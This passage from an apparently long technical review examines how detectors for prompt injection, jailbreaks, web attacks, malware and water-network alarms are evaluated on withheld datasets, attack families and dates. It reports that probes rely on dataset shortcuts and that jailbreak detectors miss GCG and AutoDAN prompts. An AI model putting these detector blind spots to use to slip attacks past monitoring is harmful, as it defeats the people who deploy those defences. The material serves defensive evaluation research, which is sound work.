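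Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is an artefact. InjecAgent is the only dataset here with instructions planted in tool outputs, so a feature that detected exactly those attacks would also lose most of its coefficient without InjecAgent. By this measure, it would count as a shortcut, although a defender would want to keep it.

Deleting all 14 shortcuts from the Llama probe also didn't close the gap. Fomin found that the mean AUC on withheld mixed datasets moved from 0.867 to 0.866, probably because other features carried the same information. Fomin accepts that although the analysis finds features that depend on a dataset, it doesn't explain why accuracy drops.

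Fomin then tried seven repairs, six on Llama-3.1-8B and the last one on Gemma. The changes are in the overall score on withheld datasets:

| Repair | Change, points |
|---|---:|
| Train so that a second classifier can't identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best separate datasets | −1.75 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse of dataset size | −1.0 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse square root of dataset size | −0.5 |
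| Give each attack category equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance attacks and benign prompts | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Delete the 22 shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 |

The second repair, which removed the directions that identify datasets, also failed. It raised accuracy on LLMail by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4, while removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing (−0.02 points). Some of the information that identifies a dataset evidently also identifies attacks, so a developer can't simply remove it. The first repair was also uneven, raising accuracy on BIPIA by 13 points and lowering it on Mosscap by 9.

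### Withholding categories instead of datasets

When AdvBench is missing from training, HarmBench is still there, and both consist of plain requests for harmful help. Fomin therefore ran a second version of the test that withholds a whole category at a time. The overall AUC fell by another 2.8 points and accuracy by 2.6, but the effect was very uneven. These are the percentages labelled correctly:

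| Category | One dataset withheld at a time | Whole category withheld |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful requests | 71.1 | 44.6 |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8 | 69.8 |
| Planted instructions | 62.3 | 61.6 |
| Benign text | 94.2 | 90.5 |

For harmful requests, most of the drop appears only when both datasets are withheld. The small drop for jailbreaks is much less reassuring than it looks, because the probe had presumably still trained on some jailbreaks. Fomin's jailbreak category consists of two datasets, but Jayavibhav and Qualifire, which are in a separate "mixed" group, also contain jailbreaks. The drop for planted instructions is small partly because the probe did 9.9 points better on LLMail when BIPIA and InjecAgent were withheld too. That 0.7-point drop is in any case too small to interpret, because elsewhere the paper gives 68% for planted instructions with one dataset withheld.

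Fomin prefers withholding datasets because results vary more within categories than between them. The probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench, for instance, although both are in the harmful category. This is a good reason to report every dataset separately, but it doesn't mean that a new dataset tests a new mechanism.

Withholding a category doesn't guarantee a new mechanism either, because the labels may not sort examples cleanly by mechanism. For example, "harmful requests" isn't an attack family in the sense used here, since a plain request for something dangerous uses no trick to get past the model's refusals.

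A probe can recognise attacks even in an unfamiliar dataset by relying on familiar words. *The Illusion of Intent* examined probes with near-perfect scores across datasets, and their AUC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 once the researchers removed the most predictive words. A probe that could no longer tell attacks from benign prompts would score about 0.5. A score below 0.10 means the probe ranked benign prompts above attacks more than nine times in ten, so the edited attacks may have contained fewer attack-like words than ordinary text. Wang, Wei and colleagues, in *False Sense of Security*, likewise found that probes for malicious input had learnt trigger words and patterns of instruction instead of harmful meaning.

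### A new attack type in familiar surroundings

If researchers withhold an attack type but keep the source datasets in training, the shortcut may survive. Suppose a team removes from Mosscap every attempt to get the password by asking for a translation, trains on the rest, and tests on those attempts. Each test prompt still starts with the same password instructions as every Mosscap attack in training, so the probe could catch them all by recognising the instructions, without having learnt anything about translation. Testing harmless questions placed after the same instructions would show the problem, but Mosscap has none.

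Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, withheld attack types more carefully. They recorded a model's activations after it read the user's task and again after it also read a document, then trained a probe on the difference. The training documents were passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and the planted instructions were harmless, such as trivia questions. The test added jailbreaks and malicious requests that were not in the training data. The probe's AUC was at least 0.99 for all six language models they tried.

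Fomin's objection that this test shares its benign text with the training data is partly right. Some test passages came from another part of SQuAD, but others came from a second collection, HotPotQA. The same kinds of passage appeared with and without planted instructions, so, unlike with Enron, a passage's source didn't indicate whether it contained one. To check that the probe wasn't just reacting to a change of subject, Abdelnabi and colleagues also compared passages containing a direct instruction to answer a question with passages that mentioned the same question in natural prose. In one model, the AUC was 0.997 at layer 23.

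The main test couldn't show how the probe handles very different benign documents. Abdelnabi and colleagues also tested it on about 13,000 examples they could not publish, including long documents, code, other languages and encodings. The AUC was 0.934, compared with 0.996 on their own test set. Retraining on similar data raised it to 0.989. Both the documents and the attacks had changed, so either could have caused the initial drop.

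Whether a detector catches an attack can depend more on the text around the attack than on the attack's own words. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 released detectors, each at a threshold that flagged 1% of benign inputs. One of them, PIGuard, caught 95.1% of BIPIA attacks but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent reads emails, calendars and bank records. PIGuard's published training data contained none of the BIPIA attacks in the test, but it did contain 1,116 other BIPIA inputs, including their emails and tables.

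That training data also included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, as short standalone prompts. Liu placed all 62 inside the output of a simulated shop's tools. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs whose attack it had trained on and 55.8% of those whose attack was new. Only nine attacks were new, so the comparison is rough, but training on an attack's wording didn't help much. The best detector on both agent benchmarks had trained on instructions planted in tool outputs, and Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the public agent data used to train it.

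### Choosing a layer and a token

Fomin reported results for layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B, although layer 27 was slightly more accurate on withheld datasets (82.3% against 81.8%). Fomin deserves credit for this, since a researcher who only wanted the highest score would have switched. An early version of the paper gives simplicity as the reason for using layer 31 and adds that the main finding holds at every layer and token tried.

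The choice of token turns out to matter more. Fomin tried layers 27 and 31 at two places, the last token of the user's message and the final token of the whole prompt, which belongs to the markup that opens the model's reply. The last column of this table is calculated from the published scores:

| Layer and token | All 17 datasets | LLMail | Other 16 datasets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 31, end of user's message | 81.8 | 71.4 | 82.9 |
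| 31, end of prompt | 78.9 | 29.1 | 84.1 |
| 27, end of user's message | 82.3 | 84.0 | 82.1 |
| 27, end of prompt | 76.5 | 24.1 | 82.0 |

A team that had kept LLMail sealed would have compared the options on the other 16 datasets and chosen layer 31 at the end of the prompt. That setting catches 29.1% of the LLMail attacks, while Fomin's published setting catches 71.4%. Every probe in the LLMail column was trained without LLMail, so all of this difference comes from the choice of layer and token.

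One can repeat this exercise for each dataset, choosing among the seven combinations Fomin tried by their scores on the other 16 datasets. Layer 27 at the end of the user's message wins every time except when LLMail is left out. With these choices, the overall accuracy is about 77%, nearly five points below the published 81.8%. This is only an approximation, because the probes used to make each choice had trained on the dataset that was supposed to be sealed. The estimate also depends almost entirely on LLMail. Fomin may have chosen to read the activations at the end of the user's message only because the model has processed the whole message by then, which is a sensible reason.

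For the other models, Fomin chose both the layer and the token by their overall score on withheld datasets, so the withheld scores are too high as forecasts for a new dataset. This bias doesn't undermine the paper's main claim, because it narrows the gap between the two tests, and the true gap is, if anything, larger than the 8 to 16 points reported.

### What is left for confirmation

Fomin could see the withheld scores when making several other decisions. The main probe and the shortcut analysis penalise large coefficients to different degrees, and the paper doesn't explain how Fomin chose either penalty. Fomin judged all seven repairs on withheld datasets, so any that worked would have needed confirmation on a new dataset. Fomin also tried four wordings of a prompt that asks Llama whether a text is an attack. Recall on planted instructions ranged from 11.0% to 93.0%, and the false positive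 rate from 0.5% to 18.9%. Fomin published all four, so readers can see the range, but anyone who now picks a wording from that list has used those datasets for development. *CorrectGuard* (2026), which uses a language model to judge whether a guardrail's decision was correct, applied a stricter rule to its prompts by taking the worked examples in each round only from datasets that were not being withheld.

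Fomin handled the threshold better, using the conventional 0.5 throughout. The best threshold for a single withheld dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, so tuning it for each dataset would have improved the results considerably. But 0.5 is lenient, and the probe flagged 6.5% of benign prompts while catching 68% of planted instructions. When Fomin raised the threshold until the probe flagged only 0.4% of benign prompts, it caught 20.5% of planted instructions. Prompt Guard 2, a detector from Meta, caught 37.3% at the same false positive rate. Fomin set this stricter threshold using the withheld benign datasets, which a company deploying the probe wouldn't have had.

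*Gate AI* (2026) uses a single threshold for all 16 of its benchmarks, which prevents tuning the threshold for each one. But it chooses that threshold on held-out portions of the same benchmarks and uses leave-one-dataset-out only as an extra check.

All 17 of Fomin's datasets have now informed the probe's design, so none can confirm a claim about the finished probe. A team would need an eighteenth dataset for that, and would have to fix the layer, token, penalty and threshold before opening it.

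Another option is to rotate through some datasets and keep the rest out of the rotation. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) trains on three sources and tests on three fixed sets from elsewhere. Sets like these could serve for confirmation, but public datasets are hard to keep sealed. One of the three test sets comes from Qualifire, as does one of Fomin's datasets, so anyone who has read Fomin's results already has some idea which layers work on Qualifire's data. Even a properly sealed dataset is a fixed test, and Liu and Fomin both acknowledge that a defence that passes fixed tests can still be defeated by attackers who adapt to it.

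## Web-attack and jailbreak detectors with attacks withheld by family and by date

When Fomin withheld a dataset, its writers, templates and benign text disappeared from training along with its attacks, so the loss of any of these could have caused the drop in accuracy. Web attacks allow a cleaner test because security researchers already group them by the weakness they exploit, and can move an attack's payload, the text that does the damage, from one request into another. In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen withheld seven families of web attack, one at a time, from training, recalibration and the setting of every threshold.

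### Triage within a benign budget

The study examines two-tier triage. A fast program scores every request to a website, closes most of them as harmless, and escalates the suspicious ones to a slow tier, which may be a large language model or a human analyst. Nobody examines the closed requests, so any attack among them goes unnoticed.

The slow tier can examine only a limited number of requests, and because attacks are rare, harmless requests take up most of its time. The researchers therefore fixed a benign budget, the share of harmless requests that the fast tier may escalate. Their main budget was 5%, so they set the threshold at the score that 5% of the harmless calibration requests exceeded. At a site with ten million requests a day, the slow tier would still have to examine about 500,000 of them.

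The harmless requests came from a recording of visits to 692 real websites, and the attacks came from a public collection of payloads. The researchers built one fold for each of the seven attack families, such as path traversal, and put every attack from the withheld family in the test set. In each fold, they split the harmless requests and the attacks from the other six families into 60% for training, 20% for calibration and 20% for testing.

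The table shows four of the detectors. ModernBERT is a small language model that the researchers trained separately for each fold, and its figures are averages of three training runs. The n-gram model looks only at short runs of characters. The Core Rule Set is a list of hand-written rules from the security group OWASP. Jev is a commercial model that answers questions with a probability, and the researchers asked it whether each request was an attack without training it themselves. The figures are the percentages of withheld attacks that each one escalated within the 5% budget:

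| Withheld family | Attacks tested | ModernBERT | n-gram model | Core Rule Set | Jev |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cross-site scripting (runs a script in a visitor's browser) | 2,839 | 98 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Path traversal (reaches files outside the public folder) | 2,858 | 56 | 3 | 86 | 99 |
| Command execution (runs commands on the server) | 1,162 | 98 | 86 | 95 | 98 |
| SQL injection (changes a database query) | 427 | 94 | 68 | 81 | 99 |
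| Log4Shell (exploits a flaw in a logging library) | 104 | 82 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| XML external entities (makes an XML reader fetch a file) | 35 | 100 | 94 | 97 | 100 |
| Shellshock (exploits a flaw in the Bash command shell) | 23 | 100 | 91 | 87 | 100 |

ModernBERT averages 90% over the seven families, which hides its failure on traversal, much as the ASVspoof average hid the failure on S10. The smallest families contain too few attacks to give precise estimates. Even a score of 100% on 23 Shellshock attacks is compatible with a true rate of 85%.

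### One family, known and withheld

A path traversal attack puts sequences such as "../" into a file name to make the server access files outside the folder it is supposed to serve from. In the other six folds, where traversal was a known family, ModernBERT escalated 99.8% of the traversal attacks in the test sets. When the researchers withheld traversal, it escalated 55.4% of the same attacks, and the n-gram model's rate fell from 97.3% to 2.1%. Because the attacks are identical in both conditions, the drop can't be due to the new attacks being harder to detect than the old ones, as they may have been in the DARPA and ASVspoof tests.

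The size of the drop depended heavily on chance variation in training. Over ten runs with the same data and settings, ModernBERT escalated between 50% and 81% of withheld traversal attacks, with an average of 62%. Three of those runs used the same random seed and still gave 53%, 55% and 81%, because training on a graphics processor isn't exactly repeatable. All ten escalated at least 98.4% of attacks from known families, so validation on those families would have helped little in telling good runs from bad. A team that trained ten detectors and published the best on traversal would have reported 81%. The researchers used the 81% run for several later tests because it was the one they had saved, and they point out that this favours ModernBERT.

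Sealing traversal requires keeping it out of calibration as well as training, because some thresholds depend on attack examples. The threshold for the 5% budget is set from harmless requests alone, so adding traversal attacks to the calibration data would not have changed it, and the whole drop from 99.8% to 55.4% comes from training. But someone still has to choose the budget, and a team that looked at the traversal results first would have had a reason to prefer 5%, because ModernBERT escalated only 35% of withheld traversal at a budget of 1%.

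To recalibrate a detector, the researchers used harmless requests and attacks from the known families to fit a curve that converts its raw score into a probability of attack. ModernBERT scored many withheld traversal attacks higher than most harmless requests but lower than almost all known attacks, so the curve gave them very low probabilities. In the three main runs, an average of 56% of withheld traversal attacks received a probability below 0.05, although the AUC was still 0.889. ModernBERT did worst on attacks written with plain dot-dot sequences, 76% of which fell below 0.05, so unusual encodings weren't the main problem. If the calibration data had included traversal attacks, the curve would have assigned higher probabilities to the same scores. The detector would have looked less overconfident, but its ability to distinguish attacks from harmless requests would have been unchanged.

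The study also tried a conformal rule, which uses the scores of known attacks to set a threshold meant to close no more than 5% of attacks. The guarantee holds if new attacks resemble the calibration attacks. With ModernBERT, the rule closed 1.2% of attacks from known families and 65% of the withheld traversal attacks. If the researchers had kept traversal out of training but included it in calibration, its low scores would have lowered the threshold until the rule again closed only about 5% of attacks overall, and the rule would have escalated more harmless requests. It would then have appeared to meet its guarantee on an "unseen" family that had helped set the threshold. The study didn't test this condition, so the size of the effect is unknown.

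### What the development set contained

The researchers disclose one gap in the seal. Before they built the folds, they set aside 5% of the data as a development set. They used it to settle how to write each request as text, to check the wording of their questions on four models and a setting on one of them, and to decide whether an older language model was good enough to include. For that decision, they measured the older model's performance on cross-site scripting and SQL injection, both of which the study later withheld.

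The development set probably included attacks from most of the other families too. The study lists 3,000 traversal payloads but tested only 2,858, leaving out 142, or about 5%. Some attacks are also missing from the test for every other family except XML external entities.

This weakens the seal only a little. The 5% wasn't used for training, calibration or testing. The researchers had written the questions before any run and didn't change them afterwards, so checking the wording on these examples didn't lead them to pick a better version. A leak through the format of the requests is more plausible, since someone who has seen the attacks could choose a format that makes them easier to detect. But such a leak should have raised the scores on withheld families, so it can't explain ModernBERT's failure on traversal. It is a bigger concern for Jev's high scores. A stricter study would have chosen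 the format using attacks from outside the seven families.

### Controls for the shape of a request

The public benchmark that supplied the attacks sends every payload in the same bare request, with a single parameter (a named value, such as the words typed into a search box) called "p". To test whether this format gave the attacks away, the researchers built a format control, a classifier that receives the type of request, the host, the path and the parameter names, but none of the values. It had an AUC of 1.000 on the original benchmark, so a detector could have caught every withheld family perfectly without reading any payloads.

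The researchers removed this clue by putting each payload into a real recorded request, in place of one parameter's value. They also dropped harmless requests without parameters, since having none would have marked a request as harmless. The format control's AUC fell to 0.496, which is chance. The resulting attacks are somewhat artificial. A traversal payload may end up in a search box, and a Shellshock payload in a parameter can't reach the software it is meant to attack. The test therefore measures only whether a detector recognises the text.

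Another clue remained in how the payloads were encoded. The benchmark writes certain characters as codes, and the code for an opening bracket appears in at least 67% of the attacks in four of the families, but in none of the traversal attacks and only 0.2% of harmless requests. When the researchers decoded the values and retrained the n-gram model, it escalated 15% of withheld cross-site scripting attacks, down from 88%, and 14% of withheld command execution attacks, down from 86%. The model had mostly learnt how the benchmark writes its attacks. ModernBERT's results on these two families barely changed, so its success there doesn't depend on the codes.

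A dataset from a 2007 competition shows how much a clue shared across attack families can distort a test on withheld families. In four of its six withheld families, between 70% and 99% of the attacks contain a run of three or more encoded spaces, compared with 0.1% of harmless requests. ModernBERT escalated at least 82.9% of the attacks in every withheld family, and even the n-gram model escalated at least 78.6%. Jev, which did best on the main data, escalated only 10% of the attacks in one family. Jev also gave 91.8% of this dataset's harmless requests a probability above 0.5, compared with 0.6% in the main data, so a threshold that suits one source of harmless traffic can be useless on another.

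The researchers also tested exploits for 423 vulnerabilities registered in 2025 or 2026. They took these from templates written for a vulnerability scanner, a program that checks websites for known flaws, so the requests look unlike ordinary browsing whether or not they contain an attack. For 62 of the requests, the researchers therefore made a benign twin, in which a legitimate value such as a search term or file name replaces the attack and everything else stays the same. They also trained some detectors on older exploits, from 2015 to 2024, as a company with such records might do. These are the percentages escalated:

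| Detector | 423 recent exploits | 62 exploit requests | Their benign twins |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jev | 98 | 100 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model | 82 | 84 | 2 |
| Core Rule Set | 66 | 74 | 2 |
| ModernBERT, without older exploits | 68 | 67 | 1 |
| ModernBERT, with older exploits | 99 | 100 | 89 |
| n-gram model, without older exploits | 41 | 39 | 3 |
| n-gram model, with older exploits | 94 | 87 | 52 |
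| Format control, with older exploits | 93 | 100 | 100 |

These detectors had largely learnt what a scanner's requests look like. After training on older exploits, ModernBERT caught almost all the later ones, but it also escalated 89% of the matched harmless requests. A classifier that never received a parameter value did nearly as well on the exploits.

Jev is a less clear case. It scored every exploit request above that request's harmless twin, so it did respond to the attack itself. But its threshold came from ordinary browsing, and many harmless requests with a scanner's format also scored above it. Jev's detection rate is 63 points higher than its false-alarm rate on the twins, compared with 73 points for the Core Rule Set and 82 for Qwen2.5-7B.

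### What hosted models may already have learnt

Jev escalated at least 97.6% of every withheld family, as did Clef, a similar model hosted by the internet company Cloudflare. But withholding a family had very little effect on these two models, because the researchers never trained them and recalibration doesn't change the order of a model's scores. Within the benign budget, each model therefore makes the same decision on a request whichever family the researchers withhold.

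Neither developer has fully disclosed its training data, which may well include these attacks. The payload lists in the study are public, and Log4Shell and Shellshock were widely discussed. The scores therefore show only how well the models work for a company that has no attack examples of its own.

Possible earlier exposure to an attack family weakens a good result on that family much more than a bad one. ModernBERT was also pretrained on a large body of text that may have described path traversal, but it still missed much of the withheld family. Such exposure would, if anything, have made the attacks easier to catch, so it is no reason to discount the failure.

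The researchers tried to replay Log4Shell, disclosed in December 2021, with a language model trained before that date. They left the model out because it ranked cross-site scripting and SQL injection below harmless requests on the development set. A replay with the Core Rule Set worked better because anyone can read its rules. The June 2021 release has no rule written for Log4Shell, but it blocked all the withheld Log4Shell payloads sent in a parameter because an existing rule against shell commands happened to match their punctuation. It also blocked 2.4% of harmless requests. The same release blocked only 2% of the payloads sent in a header (information sent along with the request), because that rule doesn't check headers.

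Another way to avoid the problem is to test on attacks that appeared after the model was released. For 9 of the usable exploits, the US vulnerability database published the vulnerability after Jev's release on 15 September 2026. Jev escalated all 9, so the 95% lower bound on its true rate is 66%. Clef was released on 1 October and escalated 4 of the 5 published after that, which gives a lower bound of only 28%. The dates are also imperfect cutoffs, because people may discuss a vulnerability before the database publishes it, and Clef could have changed since its release, as Cloudflare doesn't give it a version number.

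Since Jev raised false alarms on the twins, it may have escalated some of the 9 exploits for their format, but that probably doesn't fully explain why it caught them all. Each exploit had about two requests and counted as escalated if either request was. If each request had an independent 37% chance of escalation regardless of content, Jev would have caught all 9 only about 1% of the time.

The results for Qwen2.5-7B cover a larger sample. The model was released in September 2024, before any of the 423 dated exploits were published, and it escalated 82% of them but only 2% of the twins. That is fairly good evidence that a language model can recognise attacks written after its training. However, many of those attacks were new examples of old methods, such as SQL injection in a different piece of software.

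### Separation by date in malware research

Malware researchers began separating training and test data by date because random splits had made their detectors look much better than they were. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) tested Android malware detectors on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, 10% of them malicious. In malware research, a "family" is a group of closely related programs, usually narrower than the set of all attacks with the same mechanism. After a random split, a detector has usually trained on at least one member of each family and can often recognise the rest, but it won't have that advantage with families that appear later.

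The table gives the F1 scores of two published detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, under four arrangements. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of flagged apps that are malicious. A perfect score is 1.

| How the dates were arranged | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random split | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on later apps, tested on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
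| Later malware in the test, but harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Trained on earlier apps, tested on later ones | 0.58 | 0.32 |

In the third arrangement, all the test malware is newer than the training malware, but if the harmless apps come from another period, a detector can tell the two groups apart by their age, for example by whether they use a recent Android feature. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore require harmless and malicious test apps to come from the same period. Their other two rules are that every training app must be older than every test app, and that the share of malware in the test must match the share in the real world.

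The third rule matters because F1 depends on how common malware is. When 90% of the apps in both training and testing were malicious, Drebin scored 0.94 and MaMaDroid 0.96, even with training apps that predated the test apps. Labeling every app malicious would have scored 0.95.

The rules also cover tuning. To choose how much malware to include in training, Pendlebury and colleagues split the training period itself by date and used its later part for validation, so the test apps played no part in the choice. They then trained on 2014, measured F1 for each month of 2015 and 2016, and summarised the result as the area under time:

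AUT = 1/(N − 1) × sum over k from 1 to N − 1 of [f(k) + f(k + 1)]/2

Here f(k) is the F1 score in month k and N is the number of months, so AUT is close to the average F1 score over the test period. It was 0.58 for Drebin, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a neural network using Drebin's features. MaMaDroid would have ranked first on the best scores in the original papers, and a random split of the new data would have put Drebin and the neural network about level. The choice of split can therefore change which detector a team selects, as well as how good it appears.

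The extended version of *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) enlarged the Android collection to 259,230 apps over five years and added Windows programs and PDF files. Detectors lost less of their accuracy over time on Windows programs and PDF files than on Android apps. The difficulty of a date split therefore depends on what changes between training and testing.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

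Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, applied the same approach to jailbreaks. They could not use a chat company's private traffic, so they partly reconstructed how jailbreaks spread between February and December 2023. They recovered the votes for 76 jailbreak templates from 188 archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people posted templates and voted on them. They treated the day a template had the most net votes as the day it appeared.

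They then drew ten jailbreaks for each day. Half the time, on average, they weighted the choice by a template's total votes, to imitate a novice who picks something well known. Otherwise they weighted it by the template's recent gain in votes, to imitate an experienced user who follows what is new. They combined most of the templates with a different harmful request each time. They also added about 900 jailbreaks from online forums, which they checked by hand, for a total of roughly 3,900. The 19,650 benign prompts came from real conversations over the same months, so the data follows the rule that both classes should share a period.

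A detector trained on the first month caught 95.8% of later jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and 94.5% of those in the final month. The researchers also retrained detectors every week and tested each on the following week. Retraining on human labels raised recall over the whole period to 99.7%, and retraining on the detector's own verdicts, with no new human labels, did equally well. But the second method depended on having enough labelled data at the start. When the first detector had only a week of labelled data and the false positive rate was 1%, retraining on its own verdicts gave a recall of 97.5%, slightly worse than the 98.0% without retraining.

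In the weekly test, each week's prompts serve once as unseen test data and then become training data, so later prompts can't influence how an earlier detector is trained. They can still influence its design, because Piet and colleagues compared several retraining intervals and underlying models on the same ten months of data.

The high scores probably also reflect repetition. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from fewer than 80 templates, or around 40 prompts each. Once a template is in the training data, later copies differ mainly in the harmful request. The dataset also excludes multi-turn attacks, role-plays written for a single request, and attacks produced by automated search. Many of the remaining jailbreaks tell the model to act as a character or enter a special mode, so later ones may use the same mechanism as those from the first month.

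To test more clearly different attacks, Piet and colleagues generated prompts with GCG and AutoDAN, which search automatically for text that makes a model comply. None of these prompts appeared in the dataset. The detector, retrained weekly, caught 12% of the 1,200 GCG prompts and 9% of the 1,600 AutoDAN prompts.

Piet and colleagues also built a monitor that checks what a prompt does. When a prompt produces a harmful answer, the monitor removes the harmful request, inserts ten others in turn, and counts how many kinds of harm appear in the answers. It caught 59% of the GCG prompts and 40% of the AutoDAN prompts, whereas a detector that had learnt from the wording of earlier jailbreaks mostly missed these attacks. On the dated jailbreaks, the monitor did worse than the retrained detector, partly because it isn't designed to catch attempts that fail.

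### A later attack or a different mechanism

GCG was published in July 2023, halfway through the dataset's ten months. Retraining until December didn't prepare the detector for it, because the prompts the researchers had collected included no GCG attacks. The detector caught almost every jailbreak that was new by date but missed most attacks that worked differently, including some that were months old.

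The two kinds of split therefore support different claims. A split by date estimates how well a detector will handle the attacks people send next, including any that copy old ones. A company needs this estimate to decide how often to retrain. If people keep reusing the same mechanism, a high score is accurate for that purpose but doesn't measure how well the detector would handle a new mechanism. Even the exploits published after Jev's release belonged to known classes of attack.

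Withholding an attack family keeps its mechanism out of development, even if that mechanism is common in real traffic. Researchers can do this immediately, with thousands of examples, and can compare results on the same attacks with the family withheld and with it included, as with path traversal. But the withheld mechanism is usually old, so a pretrained model may have learnt it already, and the researchers know about it when they design the detector.

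A date split protects better against both, provided that the attacks don't yet exist when the researchers finalize the detector and its thresholds. *TESSERACT* and *JailbreaksOverTime* enforced date order on attacks their researchers had already collected, which keeps later examples out of fitting, but researchers could still know about them. Waiting for new attacks avoids this but gives small samples. The five weeks between Jev's release and the last collection of exploits produced nine usable cases, none from a new class of attack.

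## A study that opened new attack families in sealed rounds

Security researchers who test on real attacks must wait for someone to invent new ones. With a simulator, they can create new kinds of events, keep them sealed until a design is finished, and then generate as many examples as they need. Mu, Jiang and colleagues did this in HydroJEV, an October 2026 preprint on alarms in simulated water networks. They tested in six rounds and introduced events with new mechanisms in the first, third and fourth.

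### Alarms with four possible causes

An alarm in a water network can come from an attack on the control system, a pipe or pump failure, a change in demand or operator switching, or a sensor fault. HydroJEV is meant to tell these four causes apart. Mu and colleagues simulated events in C-Town, a public model network with 388 junctions, 7 tanks and 11 pumps. Each example contains a six-hour window of readings and ten checks that compare the readings with one another or with a simulation of normal operation.

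Jev, the commercial model from the web-attack study, receives this evidence and a written definition of each cause, and returns a probability for each cause. The team compared it with a hand-written rule tree, a logistic regression trained on 200 labelled windows, and several large language models. The main score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four causes, and guessing gives about 0.25.

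The team used a reference family of events for development and kept three unseen families, A, B and C, for testing. Each family covers all four causes, so a HydroJEV family includes several mechanisms, and only a quarter of its events are attacks. The individual event types within a family are closer to what this report has so far called attack families.

The families differ, for example, in their physical faults. In the reference family a pipe bursts, so water escapes and pressure drops nearby. Family A includes a closed pipe, which blocks the flow but loses no water. Family B includes a worn pump, which no longer performs to specification. Family C, which the team calls the look-alike family, includes a pump that stops unexpectedly and a leak that slowly grows. That leak is arguably a slow burst, so even family C isn't entirely new.

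### Rounds 1 and 2: family A

Before round 1, the designers had worked only with reference events. They finished the rule tree before querying Jev, then chose the wording of Jev's question on 40 development windows and never changed it. They also used Jev's average answer on those windows to correct its tendency to attribute events to physical faults too often. Every round had one test set from the reference family and one from an unseen family, and the designers wrote down the primary tests beforehand.

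Round 1 had only 40 windows in each set, and one of its four primary tests succeeded. On family A, Jev scored 0.144 higher than the rule tree, but with so few windows the 95% interval ran from −0.044 to 0.325. In round 2 the team drew 200 new windows from family A and Jev scored 0.044 lower than the rule tree, so its lead in round 1 was probably luck.

Mu and colleagues call the round 2 set sealed. That is accurate for the windows, which nobody had evaluated, but the team already knew how each method had done on family A, so that family was no longer unseen. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) warns that researchers who keep adjusting an analysis to the same held-out data can easily overfit to those data, and offers an algorithm that prevents this. Drawing fresh windows also prevents overfitting to particular windows, but a design could still fit family A as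 a whole too closely.

Round 1 also had an ordinary data leak: three of the 40 reference test windows were identical to development windows. The simulator builds each window from a seed, and when an event hadn't yet had any physical effect, the program added 100,000 to the seed and tried again. The development seeds started at 1,300,000 and the round 1 reference seeds at 1,500,000, so a development window that needed two retries could end up with a test seed. The team kept the results, disclosed the error, and spaced the seeds properly from round 2 onwards.

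### The classifier's deficit on missing event types

The test that succeeded in round 1 also succeeded in each of the next three rounds. It compared Jev with the classifier on event types that the classifier had not been trained on. For each type in the reference family, the team retrained the classifier without that type and then tested it on examples of that type, while Jev needed no retraining.

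| Round | Jev | Classifier, event type missing | Classifier's deficit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.620 | 0.259 | 0.361 |
| 2 | 0.628 | 0.240 | 0.387 |
| 3 | 0.628 | 0.238 | 0.390 |
| 4 | 0.644 | 0.227 | 0.417 |

The same classifier scored between 0.887 and 0.934, far above Jev, when its training data included every event type. Mu and colleagues reasonably conclude that it failed on mechanisms its labels had never covered, since it wasn't weak in general.

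It would be misleading to read the deficit as Jev's advantage on unseen attacks, though.

The classifier had not seen the event types, but Jev's designers knew them from developing on the reference family. Jev's question even describes some of them, the family's normal events, by defining a normal change as consumption that is higher, lower or differently timed than usual, or as an operator switching equipment. This is the same leak as adding a description of planted instructions to a detector's prompt.

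The set-up also seems to have made part of the failure inevitable. In the 200-window reference sets, all 50 physical faults are bursts. If the training data had the same make-up, removing the bursts removed every physical fault, and a classifier can't predict a cause it has no examples of. Assuming Jev's F1 on bursts was close to its overall score of about 0.63, this would account for roughly 0.16 of the deficit. It can't explain the rest. The classifier also missed every rise in demand when only that type was missing, although the training data still included falls in demand and operator switches as examples of normal changes.

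The ranking reversed on the unseen families. The classifier, trained on all the reference types, averaged 0.69 on the four new-family sets in C-Town, while Jev averaged 0.51. Most of the new events were evidently similar enough to the training data for the classifier to recognise them, but it could fail completely on those that weren't. It recognised none of the worn pumps in family B, misclassifying them as attacks, while Jev recognised 65%.

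### A screening cascade from design to final test

In round 2 the team also compared Jev with seven large language models. Four of the 14 comparisons were statistically significant, and the language model did better in all four. But the two best models took 20 to 40 times as long as Jev to decide. The team therefore designed a cascade in which Jev classifies each window first. If Jev classifies it as benign, meaning a normal change or a faulty sensor, and the rule tree confirms this, the cascade accepts the result. Every other window goes to a language model, called the reviewer. The primary tests used glm-5.2, one of the two best models in round 2, as the reviewer.

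A simpler design, the rule cascade, accepts every benign verdict from Jev and passes the remaining windows to the rule tree.

The designers had seen all the round 2 answers when they built both cascades, so the reference family and family A were development data. For round 3, which opened family B, they set a criterion for the cascade that included the reviewer. On both test sets, it had to score no more than 0.03 below the reviewer alone, and it had to accept at least 15% of the windows.

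The team wrote this down before sending any round 3 window to a language model. That timing protects the comparison of scores. It protects the 15% minimum less well, because the share accepted depends only on Jev and the rule tree, and the team could have obtained their answers earlier. The actual shares were more than twice the minimum, so its exact value made no difference.

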